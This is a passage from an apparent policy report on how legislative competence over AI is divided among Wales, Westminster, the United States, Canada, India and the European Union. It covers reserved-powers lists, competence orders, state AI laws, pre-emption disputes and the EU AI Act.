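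There is some evidence that companies hold models back. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of releases reached the UK later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU. But the UK had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The gap between the two figures is also fairly small given how much more AI legislation the EU has.

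Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with Smith's description of the cyber clause, which would let ministers order developers to test their models. Reynolds might answer that a power to order tests after a cyber incident is different from a duty to test every model before release. Whether the two differ in practice will depend on what the regulations require.

A UK decision not to legislate does not make a matter reserved. If the Senedd had the power to license the training of frontier models before Reynolds spoke, it still had it afterwards. His argument does give UK ministers a reason to oppose such a licence, because a developer that objected to a Welsh law might withdraw its model from the whole UK to avoid working out which customers were in Wales.

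### What devolved governments do without AI laws

Devolved governments have mostly acted on AI through policy, funding and guidance, which are quicker to change than an Act. Scotland has an AI strategy for 2026 to 2031 and a public register of AI systems used by its public bodies. The Scottish argument in September 2026 over a moratorium on new data centres was about planning, which is devolved in both Scotland and Wales.

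The Welsh Government's AI plan of November 2025 likewise concentrates on hospitals, schools and councils. Section 60 of the Government of Wales Act 2006 gives Welsh ministers a broad power to promote the economic, social or environmental well-being of Wales. They can use it to fund AI training for small businesses, for example, without a new law from the Senedd. A health board that answers to the Welsh ministers will usually follow their guidance on AI, but a software company in California has no particular reason to do so.

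This pattern helps to explain why the Learned Society of Wales called AI a reserved matter in 2025, although the list of reserved matters does not mention it. Westminster was making most of the AI law. UK ministers were responsible for data protection, online services and the AI Security Institute, while Welsh ministers published plans and guidance. The Welsh Government accepted that the "vast majority" of the data bill was about reserved matters.

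But the data bill was mostly reserved because it dealt with subjects such as personal data and consumer protection, and the cyber bill because it dealt with telecommunications and national security. AI was not the reason in either case. The practice therefore supports only the narrower claim that Westminster controls many of the subjects an ambitious AI law would touch.

The Welsh Government has not been consistent either. Nine months after its economy secretary called AI regulation a reserved matter, it rejected the broad reading of "internet services", which would have been one of the easiest ways to justify that claim. McHarg suggests that politicians can use uncertainty about competence to avoid responsibility for their choices. That may not have been the reason here, but it is certainly easier to tell an opposition member that AI is reserved than to explain which uses of it are devolved.

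### Northern Ireland and the EU's AI Act

Northern Ireland is also subject to many EU rules on goods under the Windsor Framework, the UK's agreement with the EU on trade there. These rules, listed in an annex to the agreement, still apply so that goods can cross the Irish border without checks.

When the EU amends or replaces a law on the list, the new version normally applies in Northern Ireland automatically. Thirty members of its Assembly, from at least two parties, can ask the UK Government to block the change through a procedure called the Stormont brake. Members tried this in December 2024 over chemical labels, but the government decided their request did not meet the conditions.

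The EU's AI Act was an entirely new law, so it did not apply automatically. A joint UK-EU committee would have to add it to the list, and had not done so when the Act came into force in August 2024. A UK minister generally needs the Assembly's approval, with support from both unionists and nationalists, before agreeing to an addition. One exception covers laws that would not create a new regulatory border between Northern Ireland and Great Britain. The AI Act would be hard to fit into that exception, because a Manchester firm would have to meet AI rules in Belfast that did not apply in Cardiff.

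Some EU rules on AI can nevertheless apply in Northern Ireland through older entries on the list. The EU's medical device regulation is listed, so a company selling a program that analyses breast scans has to meet EU device rules in Belfast, while the UK's own regulations apply in Swansea. The EU's machinery directive is also listed. The regulation replacing it is due to apply from January 2027 and covers certain safety components that use machine learning, such as a system that stops a factory robot when a person comes too close.

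The AI Act can also bind a company in Northern Ireland without being part of the law there. It applies to businesses outside the EU that sell AI systems inside it, and to some whose systems produce results that people in the EU use. A Belfast firm that sold AI recruitment software to employers in Dublin would have to comply, just as a firm in Cardiff or California would.

The Internal Market Act protects the access of Northern Irish goods to the rest of the UK, so a Belfast manufacturer could sell an AI device in Wales if the device met the rules that apply in Northern Ireland, even if the Senedd had set a different standard.

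The Northern Ireland Assembly has more freedom than the Senedd to legislate on work. Employment law is a transferred matter in Northern Ireland, so the Assembly could restrict software that sets care workers' shifts without having to present the law as a measure about the quality of care. The same AI rule could be invalid if the Senedd passed it.

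## Changing the lists after a technology arrives

Removing employment from the Senedd's list of reserved matters would give it the same freedom as the Northern Ireland Assembly to regulate software used at work. UK law provides two ways to do this. One requires the agreement of both Westminster and the Senedd, while the other legally requires only Westminster's.

### Who can amend a list

Section 109 of the Government of Wales Act 2006 allows the monarch to amend the list of reserved matters by Order in Council, a type of order that ministers draft. Both Houses of Parliament and the Senedd must approve the draft. Section 109 previously applied to the Welsh list of conferred subjects, and *What is a Section 109 Order?* (Thomas, 2014) explains that an order could add subjects to that list, restrict them or clarify the wording. Section 30 of the Scotland Act 1998 works in much the same way,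 but requires the Scottish Parliament's approval instead of the Senedd's.

The formal steps can be quick. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 24th November 2010* (2010) records that MPs approved a section 109 order without debate, five weeks after ministers laid it before them. The Queen made the order on 15 December, 55 days after it was laid. There was little to argue about because the order mainly brought the old list into line with powers the Assembly already had.

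The section 30 order that allowed Scotland's 2014 independence referendum took about four months, from the two governments' agreement in October 2012 to February 2013. But either side can refuse an order. UK governments turned down later requests for a second referendum, which led to the Supreme Court case of 2022.

The UK Parliament can also amend either list through an ordinary Act. According to Thomas, the two governments had agreed that Welsh ministers should seek the Assembly's consent to such changes, and UK departments were under official guidance to prefer a section 109 order whenever feasible. The agreement and the guidance, like the Sewel convention, do not limit what Parliament can do.

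### Asking for powers one subject at a time

From 2007 to 2011, Wales's system of Assembly Measures depended on frequent amendment because the Assembly had to ask for each new "matter", usually through a legislative competence order.

The Welsh Government normally agreed a draft with UK departments. A committee of the Assembly, the Commons Welsh Affairs Committee and the Lords Constitution Committee then examined it. The two governments revised the draft, the Assembly and both Houses voted on it, and the Queen approved it. According to evidence from Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, two legal academics counted six stages in the process, the Lords committee counted ten, and a Plaid Cymru MP counted 27.

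*Summary of the legislative powers gained by the National Assembly since 2007* (Roberts and Nicholson, 2011) lists fifteen successful orders. The Welsh Government proposed thirteen and individual Assembly members proposed two. They took between 126 and 980 days from introduction to royal approval, with a median of 358. One order added exceptions but no powers. The Queen approved five on the same day in April 2010, just before a general election, which suggests that a deadline helped.

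The system was slower than these figures suggest. The Welsh Government announced an order on the Welsh language in June 2007 but did not introduce it until February 2009, so its official time of 373 days leaves out the first twenty months. The figures also exclude orders that failed. The All Wales Convention (2009), which the Welsh Government set up to assess public views on the Assembly's powers, found that four of the nine orders proposed by individual members would not proceed.

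Some matters were added by UK Acts instead. The convention thought this route was quicker, but it required a suitable bill and gave the Assembly no formal say. By February 2011, UK Acts had added 20 matters and orders had added 47. If the UK Parliament passed an AI bill, a clause in it might be the Senedd's quickest way to gain a related power. But the business secretary has ruled out a law on frontier models, which would be the most obvious bill to use.

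#### The environment order

The slowest order concerned waste, pollution and nuisances such as noise. The Welsh Government introduced it on 6 June 2007. According to the Welsh Affairs Committee's *Evidence to the National Assembly for Wales Constitutional Affairs Committee* (2010), negotiations with UK departments then took two years, although the order largely covered subjects that Welsh ministers already administered.

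The Wales Office's *Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of the Proposed National Assembly for Wales (Legislative Competence) (Environment)* (2009) contains the version that resulted from those talks. The power over waste excluded postal services, decommissioned military explosives and radioactive material at military premises. The power over pollution excluded the composition of tractor fuel. The draft also added exceptions on aviation, shipping and nuclear energy under headings other than the environment.

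Committees in Cardiff and London objected to the number of exceptions. In October 2009 the Lords Constitution Committee called the order "perilously close to the borderline of what is constitutionally acceptable", mainly because it was so hard to understand. The Secretary of State replied that environmental law was itself complicated and affected many other policies. Rhodri Morgan, then First Minister, said much of the complexity came from negotiations with UK departments.

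The order received royal approval on 10 February 2010, but it only gave the Assembly permission to make law. The Assembly still had to pass the Waste (Wales) Measure 2010 before it could change the rules on waste.

An order on AI would probably have been more like this one than like the 126-day order, which mostly concerned concessionary travel. Morgan told the All Wales Convention that broader orders took longer because more UK departments had to examine them. The departments responsible for health, business, policing and defence would all have had reason to examine an order on AI.

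#### Why Wales abandoned the system

Critics had other complaints besides slowness. RSPB Cymru, a conservation charity, thought many orders were so narrow that Wales could obtain thousands without ever having a coherent set of powers. Kirsty Williams, then leader of the Welsh Liberal Democrats, complained that witnesses gave evidence in Cardiff and then repeated it in London within ten days.

People also disagreed about what MPs should decide. The Deputy First Minister thought they should ask whether the Assembly ought to have a power, not what it planned to do with it. The business group CBI Wales wanted more discussion of how the Assembly would use each power. The CBI's request was reasonable, but it slowed the system because politicians in effect debated the policy twice, first when Wales asked for the power and again when it made the law.

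The UK Parliament's *Whitehall delays hamper new Welsh Assembly powers, say MPs* (2010) reports that the Welsh Affairs Committee judged the system effective in January 2010, although its chair complained about orders disappearing into the "black hole of Whitehall". The All Wales Convention, however, concluded that conferring all the listed subjects at once would be more efficient and much clearer. It put the Welsh Government's staff costs for acquiring powers at £1.98 million in 2008–09.

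In June 2009, after a petition from the transport charity Sustrans, an Assembly committee proposed an order that would give the Assembly power to legislate on footpaths and cycle routes. Twenty months later, the Wales Office's *Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of the Proposed National Assembly for Wales (Legislative Competence)* (2011) set out the requested power in a single sentence, which Parliament had still not approved. A referendum on 3 March 2011 then brought the full conferred list into use, including "Highways", so the Assembly no longer needed the order.

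### How the reserved list has changed since 2018

The text of Schedule 7A to the *Government of Wales Act 2006*, up to date to August 2026, has 24 numbered notes recording amendments. One records the creation of the list, and the table sorts the other 23. Several notes often relate to the same change.

| Reason for the amendment | Notes | Effect on the Senedd's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the EU | 9 | Mostly none, but the product standards entry now has a cut-off date |
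| Reorganising research funding | 6 | Small: the list now reserves UK Research and Innovation by name |
| Changes of name and a corrected date | 3 | None |
| Fishing in the sea around Wales | 2 | Small gain |
| New rules on package travel and rail subsidies | 2 | Small |
| Regulating harmful subsidies | 1 | Loss |

Only the changes on product standards, fishing and harmful subsidies seem substantive. The UK Parliament made all three by Act. An Order in Council of 2021 merely tidied this list, for example by removing references to EU law and to elections to the European Parliament.

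The subsidies entry is the only completely new reservation. It covers the regulation of public subsidies that distort competition or harm other businesses. Welsh ministers can still give an AI company a grant with safety conditions attached, but the Senedd cannot make general rules on when such grants are unfair to competitors.

Parliament added this entry through the United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020, although the Senedd had refused consent to the bill. The UK Government argued that subsidy control was already reserved, but the devolved governments disagreed. The bill took 99 days from introduction to Royal Assent, so Parliament took a power away from Wales faster than it had granted one through any of the fifteen legislative competence orders.

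None of the amendments concerned AI. The wording on "linked travel arrangements" comes closest to a response to new technology. This legal category covers some holidays that people put together by booking through linked websites.

### Amendments and AI releases

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If Wales had requested a power over chatbots that day, and the request had taken as long as the environment order, the King would have approved it on 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. By then, OpenAI had already released GPT-4 and its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT, before even a request that took the median time would have been approved.

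A new model does not always make a list out of date. The Senedd's power over how hospitals use triage software, for example, doesn't depend on which model the software runs on. The pace of releases matters much more for entries that contain a computing threshold or a technical definition of AI.

### Three ways to keep an AI entry up to date

One remedy is a statute requiring the UK and Welsh governments to review the AI entries every year and publish any changes either wanted. This would help with the kind of private negotiations that delayed the environment order. The Welsh Affairs Committee had no access to those negotiations, and asked for monthly reports on every order so that it could question ministers about delays. But a review wouldn't itself amend the list, so two governments that disagreed could complete it on time and change nothing.

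Parliament could also let ministers adjust a threshold by regulations, as paragraph 129 of the list in the *Government of Wales Act 2006* already does for radioactive material. This would be much quicker than an Act, but paragraph 129 gives the power to the Secretary of State alone and does not mention the Senedd's consent. For AI, it would be fairer to let a UK minister raise the computing threshold alone, because that would reserve fewer models, but require the Senedd's consent to lower it. Such regulations would not help if computing power stopped being a good guide to danger.

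The third option is a temporary reservation, and devolution law already has similar time limits. Scotland's 2013 section 30 order allowed an independence referendum only if it took place by the end of 2014. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 let UK ministers temporarily stop the devolved legislatures from changing particular areas of former EU law, though ministers never used the power. They could create restrictions only until two years after Brexit, and each restriction would have expired after five years. Ministers had to seek consent first but could go ahead after a refusal.

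A five-year reservation for developing frontier models would give the UK Government time to find out whether it needed exclusive control. If it did nothing, the reservation would lapse and the Senedd could legislate on their development, unless another reservation applied. Developers might dislike not knowing who would regulate them in the sixth year. Parliament could extend the reservation by passing another Act, but ministers would have to argue for it again.

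An expiry date seems the most useful of these remedies because it changes what happens when the governments cannot agree. It would work best with an adjustable computing threshold, since five years is a long time to leave the figure unchanged. An exception for AI under conferred powers could also expire, but the region would regain power only over uses of AI connected with its listed subjects.

### Who bears the cost of delay

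Under conferred powers, delay mostly hurts the region. If a new technology has no connection with a listed subject, the region has to wait for an amendment to the list, while the centre can legislate immediately. The Institute of Welsh Affairs (2016) describes a comparison of Welsh orders on mental health, carers and the environment with Scottish laws on similar subjects. The Scottish Parliament, which did not need to ask for each power, did more and acted much faster. It also had more members and longer experience of making primary law, so the orders do not entirely explain the difference.

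Under reserved powers, the region can regulate an unlisted technology while the centre decides whether to reserve it. The delay is a much smaller problem for Westminster than it was for the Australian government over aviation, because Westminster can legislate without changing the list. Westminster needs a new reservation only to stop the Senedd from also legislating on the technology or changing the UK's rules for Wales.

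The Senedd still has to seek a change to the list when an existing reservation covers the technology. If ministers in Cardiff wanted to regulate the software that sets care workers' shifts, they would first have to persuade Westminster to change the employment reservation. Companies could replace that software several times before the Senedd gained that power.

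## How the United States, Canada, India and the European Union divide AI regulation

An American state, a Canadian province, an Indian state or a member of the European Union could regulate the software that sets care workers' shifts without first asking for the power to do so. The Senedd could not, even though it works under the reserved-powers model, which is supposed to favour the sub-national legislature. A country's model may therefore not be enough to predict who regulates AI there.

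### The same words with opposite meanings

The Tenth Amendment to the US Constitution uses "reserved" in the opposite sense to the Welsh list. It reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the national government nor denies to the states. In EU law, "conferral" means that the member countries have given the Union certain listed powers and kept the rest. Both systems resemble the Welsh reserved-powers model because they list the centre's powers.

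Canada and India list powers for both levels of government. India's Constitution of 1950 has one list for the national Parliament, one for the states, and a "concurrent" list of subjects on which either may legislate. Entry 97 of the national list covers any matter that the other two lists leave out.

| System | Whose powers are listed | Who gets an unlisted subject | Nearest Welsh model |
|---|---|---|---|
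| United States | The national government's | The states | Reserved powers |
| European Union | The Union's | The members | Reserved powers |
| Canada | Both levels' | Mostly the national Parliament | Conferred powers |
| India | Both levels', with a shared list | The national Parliament | Conferred powers |

The resemblance is loose. The Senedd cannot legislate on a reserved matter even if Westminster has never done so. But American states can legislate on most of the subjects listed for Congress, and EU members on most of those listed for the Union, until a valid central law displaces theirs, which Americans call pre-emption. This matters for AI because a lawyer checking a state AI bill has to find out what Congress has already done as well as read the list of powers, which is all a Welsh lawyer would have to do.

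### The United States

Congress would rely mainly on its power to regulate commerce "among the several States", which the courts have interpreted very broadly. In 1942 the US Supreme Court let Congress limit the wheat that a farmer grew for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. An AI model that a company sells across the country falls much more clearly within this power. Congress could probably pass most of the eight Welsh bills, at least as they applied to private companies.

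Congress has less power over state governments. It cannot order a state to pass a law or run a federal programme, so it would struggle to make state agencies publish a register of their AI systems, except perhaps as a condition of a grant.

This rule also complicates a simple ban on state AI laws, a problem Westminster does not face with Wales. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting, because Congress was giving orders to state legislatures. To pre-empt state law, Congress has to regulate private people or companies, for instance by giving them a right to be free of certain state rules. Congress could probably word a ban on state AI laws that way, but setting some national rules for AI companies at the same time would be safer.

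Congress hasn't displaced any state AI laws so far. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that the Senate rejected a pause on them by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and that Republicans failed to add a similar measure to a defence bill that December.

#### What the states have passed

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems that played a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, housing, loans and education. Their developers and users had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, including unintended differences in how the systems treated groups (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

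That law never took effect. Colorado's governor and attorney general both had doubts about it, and the legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new version drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes what remains as transparency and documentation duties and consumer rights that apply when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. People can correct inaccurate data and sometimes have a human review the decision. But EPIC, a privacy group, points out that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such tools and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

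Three other states have gone further in regulating developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois, covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains that developers must have plans to stop their models from causing a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. Illinois also requires an independent auditor to check whether a developer follows its own plan. All three states thus regulate the development of frontier models, the part of AI with the best case for central control, though none of their laws amounts to the licence in the eighth Welsh bill.

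In 2025, more than 40 states also introduced about 250 bills on government use of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). Many such bills fail, so the figure is better evidence of legislative interest than of enacted law.

#### The executive order

President Trump tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list the laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws might lose some federal broadband money. DLA Piper (2025) noted that Colorado was the only state the order named. Tech Policy Press reported that the final version left room for state laws on child safety, some laws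 on data centres, and rules about a state's own purchase and use of AI.

A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. The order therefore depended on finding federal law that already displaced the states' rules, and several law firms doubted there was much. Ropes & Gray (2025) expected the states to reply that Congress had repeatedly refused to restrict them and had enacted no comprehensive AI scheme that their laws could conflict with. Gibson Dunn (2025) thought the agencies were unlikely to find a legal basis for broad pre-emption, and advised businesses to keep complying with state law.

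The order's other argument was that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. American courts sometimes strike down a state law for this reason even where Congress has not legislated, mainly when the law discriminates against businesses from other states. Ropes & Gray point out that a law's effect on the market in other states is not enough to strike it down, and the Supreme Court took much the same view in 2023 when it upheld California's restrictions on pork.

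The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but another Tech Policy Press article argues that the commission has authority only over certain communications companies. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, proposed a policy on AI. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that it warned companies they may break the law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers. The commission referred to Colorado's law, although the state had removed that law's duty to prevent discrimination seven weeks earlier.

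#### Lawsuits against state laws

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. In June the Associated Press found no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law, which is true only in the sense that the government had not started a case itself.

Cooper and colleagues list xAI's four arguments, which concerned free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. Only the commerce argument is about how the Constitution divides power between the nation and the states. The Justice Department (2026) relied on equal protection alone. It objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or the sexes, while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. If a court agreed, Congress could not pass the same law either,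 because the Constitution also requires equal protection from the national government. The Justice Department's argument is therefore like a challenge to a Welsh law under the human rights test, rather than under the list of reserved matters.

The new Colorado law removed the duty at the centre of the dispute. State politicians had been trying to rewrite the earlier law long before xAI sued, though the lawsuit may have led them to act sooner.

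A dispute in Minnesota also concerns individual rights. The state banned "nudification" software, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban restricted free speech, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

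States can also use laws that do not mention AI. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. They relied on ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. A federal ban on AI-specific state laws might not affect cases like these.

#### Bills before Congress

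In June 2026 a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, published a draft law that would have pre-empted some state laws for three years. During that time, states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also have required large developers nationwide to deal with catastrophic risks. It would thus have worked rather like a temporary reservation for frontier development, leaving many rules on the use of AI to the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

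Leading members of both parties criticised it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September eleven AI bills had passed through House committees but none had reached the full House.

On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three stronger bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how quickly capabilities grow. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding national safety standards.

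None of the three would pre-empt stronger state laws. If one passed, a developer in California would have to comply with both state and national law, and the national law would set a minimum. This is a large change from 2025, when the main proposals in Congress would have removed state rules and put little in their place.

### Canada

Canada's national government tried to pass a general AI law before any province did. Ministers introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. The Act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and would have created new criminal offences, including releasing a system while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the Prime Minister ended the parliamentary session. The next government said it would not bring the Act back in the same form.

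The bill's stated subject was international and interprovincial trade in AI systems, which tied it to Parliament's listed power over trade and commerce. Canadian courts have read that power much more narrowly than American courts read Congress's commerce power. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a national law for the whole securities industry. The judges accepted that Parliament could address risks to the entire financial system, but held that the everyday regulation of brokers and investment advice belonged to the provinces.

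The AI bill could have faced the same objection. In 2023 the minister proposed seven classes of high-impact system, including software used in hiring and in health care, which are both largely provincial subjects. Selling hiring software across provincial borders doesn't turn every hiring decision into interprovincial trade.

Parliament's power over criminal law was another possible basis for the AI bill, and two Supreme Court cases suggest how far that power might have extended. In 2010 a divided court struck down much of a national law regulating fertility clinics, because those parts were really about medical practice. In 2020 it upheld, by five votes to four, a national ban on requiring a genetic test as a condition of a contract. By analogy, the bill's offences looked more likely to be upheld than its detailed duties to assess and monitor systems.

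A law limited to frontier models would have had a better chance of being upheld. When Canada's Supreme Court upheld national carbon pricing in 2021 under Parliament's general power, one important reason was that a province's failure to act could seriously harm the others. The same argument could be made for regulating a dangerous model, but it is much harder to make for a program that sorts job applications.

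While the national bill was failing, provinces made narrower laws. Since September 2023, Quebec has required businesses to tell people when a decision about them is based entirely on automated processing. A person can ask for the main reasons and put their case to a member of staff. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to disclose in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants. Alberta has rules on automated systems in its public bodies.

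Ontario could pass its hiring rule without claiming power over AI because most employment law is provincial. The default rule that gives the national Parliament power over new subjects therefore did not apply. A Canadian province could regulate care workers' rotas under the same employment powers.

### India

India's default rule favours the national government more clearly than Canada's. In a 1971 case about a wealth tax, India's Supreme Court held that the national Parliament can legislate on any subject not on the states' list. Parliament could therefore pass a law on training frontier models under the residuary entry, which covers unlisted subjects. It might not need that entry to regulate chatbots, because its own list includes telephones, broadcasting and "other like forms of communication".

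The Indian government has nevertheless chosen not to use these powers for a general AI law. In November 2025, the IT ministry published guidelines that advised relying on existing laws for now and filling gaps as they appeared. Those laws include the Information Technology Act 2000 and a 2023 data protection law. In February 2026, the ministry used its powers under the 2000 Act to require online platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video.

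Policing, public health and agriculture are on the states' list, so a state can make rules about how its police or hospitals use AI. Education and labour are on the concurrent list. In 2025 the state of Karnataka passed a law on platform work, such as driving or delivering food through an app. It requires platform companies to explain to workers how automated systems monitor them and make decisions about their work.

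The Karnataka law closely resembles the Welsh bill on rota software. It is about both work and algorithms, and Karnataka could pass it because the Constitution gives the states a share of power over work. India's residuary entry would matter only if a court decided that the law's subject was on none of the three lists.

However, Parliament's own social security law, in force since November 2025, also covers platform workers. When state and national laws on a concurrent subject conflict, the national law prevails unless the President has approved the state law. Even then, Parliament can still override the state law.

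### The European Union

The EU's treaties do not list AI among the Union's powers. The AI Act of 2024 rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Union to bring national laws closer together so that the internal market works properly. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and according to the Act's preamble, different national rules would divide the market.

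Article 114 is broad but has limits. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising, because some of the banned advertising, such as advertisements on ashtrays and parasols in hotels, had nothing to do with trade between countries. The Union therefore needed to show that its AI rules would help products and services cross borders, however strong its concern about safety.

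That explains why the Act looks so much like product law, even when it deals with schools and hospitals. A company that meets the requirements for a high-risk system can sell it in any member country. The Welsh reservation for product safety can be defended on similar grounds.

This reasoning does not easily cover police use of facial recognition, since a police force scanning a crowd is not selling anything. The Act also relies on Article 16, the Union's power over data protection, for several rules on biometric systems and policing. Some of those rules do not bind Ireland or Denmark, which have special arrangements on policing and justice.

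The AI Act prevents member countries from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless it expressly allows them. A national licence for releasing general-purpose models would probably be invalid, especially since the Act puts the European Commission in charge of supervising their providers. The treaty lets a country keep or introduce stricter rules after the Union has legislated, but only under narrow conditions and with the Commission's approval.

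The EU AI Act leaves member states more freedom in some areas than others. They can ban live facial recognition by the police altogether, and they can pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, such as limits on rota software for carers. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes.

Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025. Among other things, it requires professionals to tell clients when they use AI, requires parents' consent before children under 14 use AI, and makes harmful deepfakes a crime. It also states that it creates no new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the EU's AI Act, evidently because Italian legislators wanted to regulate only what the EU had left to them.

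### Who acted first, and what displaced their laws

The default rule only loosely predicts which level of government has led on AI regulation. By that rule alone, the states would have led in the United States, the member states in the European Union, and the national parliaments in Canada and India. Which level led also depends partly on what counts as an AI law, so the table includes narrow laws about automated decisions.

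| System | Who legislated first | Sub-national or member law | What has displaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | States, including Colorado in 2024 | A lot, including three laws on frontier models | No federal AI law; Colorado replaced its own |
| Canada | Quebec, on automated decisions | Some, mainly on privacy, hiring and public bodies | No national AI law; the main bill failed |
| India | Karnataka on platform work, then the centre on AI-generated media | Little | Nothing yet, but national labour law could |
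| European Union | The Union for a general law; Spain earlier for delivery apps | Some, mainly in areas the AI Act leaves open | The AI Act |
| Wales | Westminster, on data and vehicles | No AI Act | Reservations block many laws in advance |

Only the United States clearly matches the prediction that the level of government with power over unlisted subjects will regulate AI first. In Canada, the provinces acted first, although unlisted subjects mostly fall to the federal government. In the EU, the central institutions passed the first general AI law, although unlisted subjects belong to the member states.

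One reason is that legislators rarely regulate AI as a new subject. Ontario regulated hiring, Karnataka regulated work and the EU regulated its internal market, all of which were already within their powers. The default matters mostly for laws on developing models, and there it does fit the American evidence, since California could legislate on frontier AI without a listed power to do so.

The breadth of the centre's existing powers seems to matter at least as much as which level holds the unlisted subjects. Congress and the EU both have wide powers over trade, and in both systems unlisted subjects belong to the states or members. The EU used its power to displace national rules, while Congress couldn't agree on how to use its own.

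### When the centre cannot change the list

Westminster can add AI to the Senedd's reserved list by an ordinary Act, as it did with subsidies in 2020. The United States, Canada, India and the EU cannot extend their central powers so easily. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs a two-thirds vote in each House of Congress and then approval by 38 of the 50 states. Canada's Parliament needs the consent of at least seven of the ten provinces, together containing at least half the country's population, and a province can opt out of an amendment that takes away its powers. India needs a two-thirds vote in each House of Parliament and the agreement of half the states to change its constitutional lists of powers. Every EU member state must ratify a change to the treaties.

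These rules protect the division of powers much better than they protect particular laws. Congress could displace California's frontier law with an ordinary statute, just as Westminster could repeal a Welsh one. A federal government faces real difficulty only when it wants to act outside its existing powers, as the Australian government found with aviation. Congress already has the power to regulate most AI sold across borders, but Canada's Parliament may well lack the power to regulate how local employers and hospitals use AI.

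India's Parliament can sometimes legislate on state subjects without a constitutional amendment. The upper house can authorize it to do so, by a two-thirds vote, for a year at a time. Parliament can also pass laws to implement a treaty on any subject, so an international agreement on AI in policing would give it power that Canada's Parliament would not gain from the same treaty.

### Size, politics and the location of AI companies

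California has about 39 million people, thirteen times as many as Wales, so withdrawing a model from California would cost a developer far more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have their headquarters there, so California can regulate much of their work where it happens. Even with California's constitutional powers, Wales could not expect the same compliance from these companies.

Where AI companies are based may also affect what legislators regulate. Colorado, which is not home to the leading developers, started by regulating AI used in decisions about jobs and loans. But New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI without being the industry's main base, so location is only part of the explanation.

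Party politics matters too, but views on state AI laws cross party lines. The Illinois bill on frontier models passed almost unanimously, and Republicans have also introduced state AI bills. Colorado's Democratic governor supported a ten-year national moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC. WLF (2026), a legal foundation, argued that pre-emption would need a compromise between the parties even with every branch of the federal government involved, and Congress has not reached one.

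In the EU, ministers from the member governments voted on the AI Act and could bargain over what it left to them. American state governments have no vote in Congress, and the Senedd has none at Westminster. This difference may be part of why the EU could displace national rules with relatively little resistance.

Four systems are too few to separate these influences. Wales's change of model in 2018 doesn't help much either, because few people were drafting AI laws for Wales in 2017.
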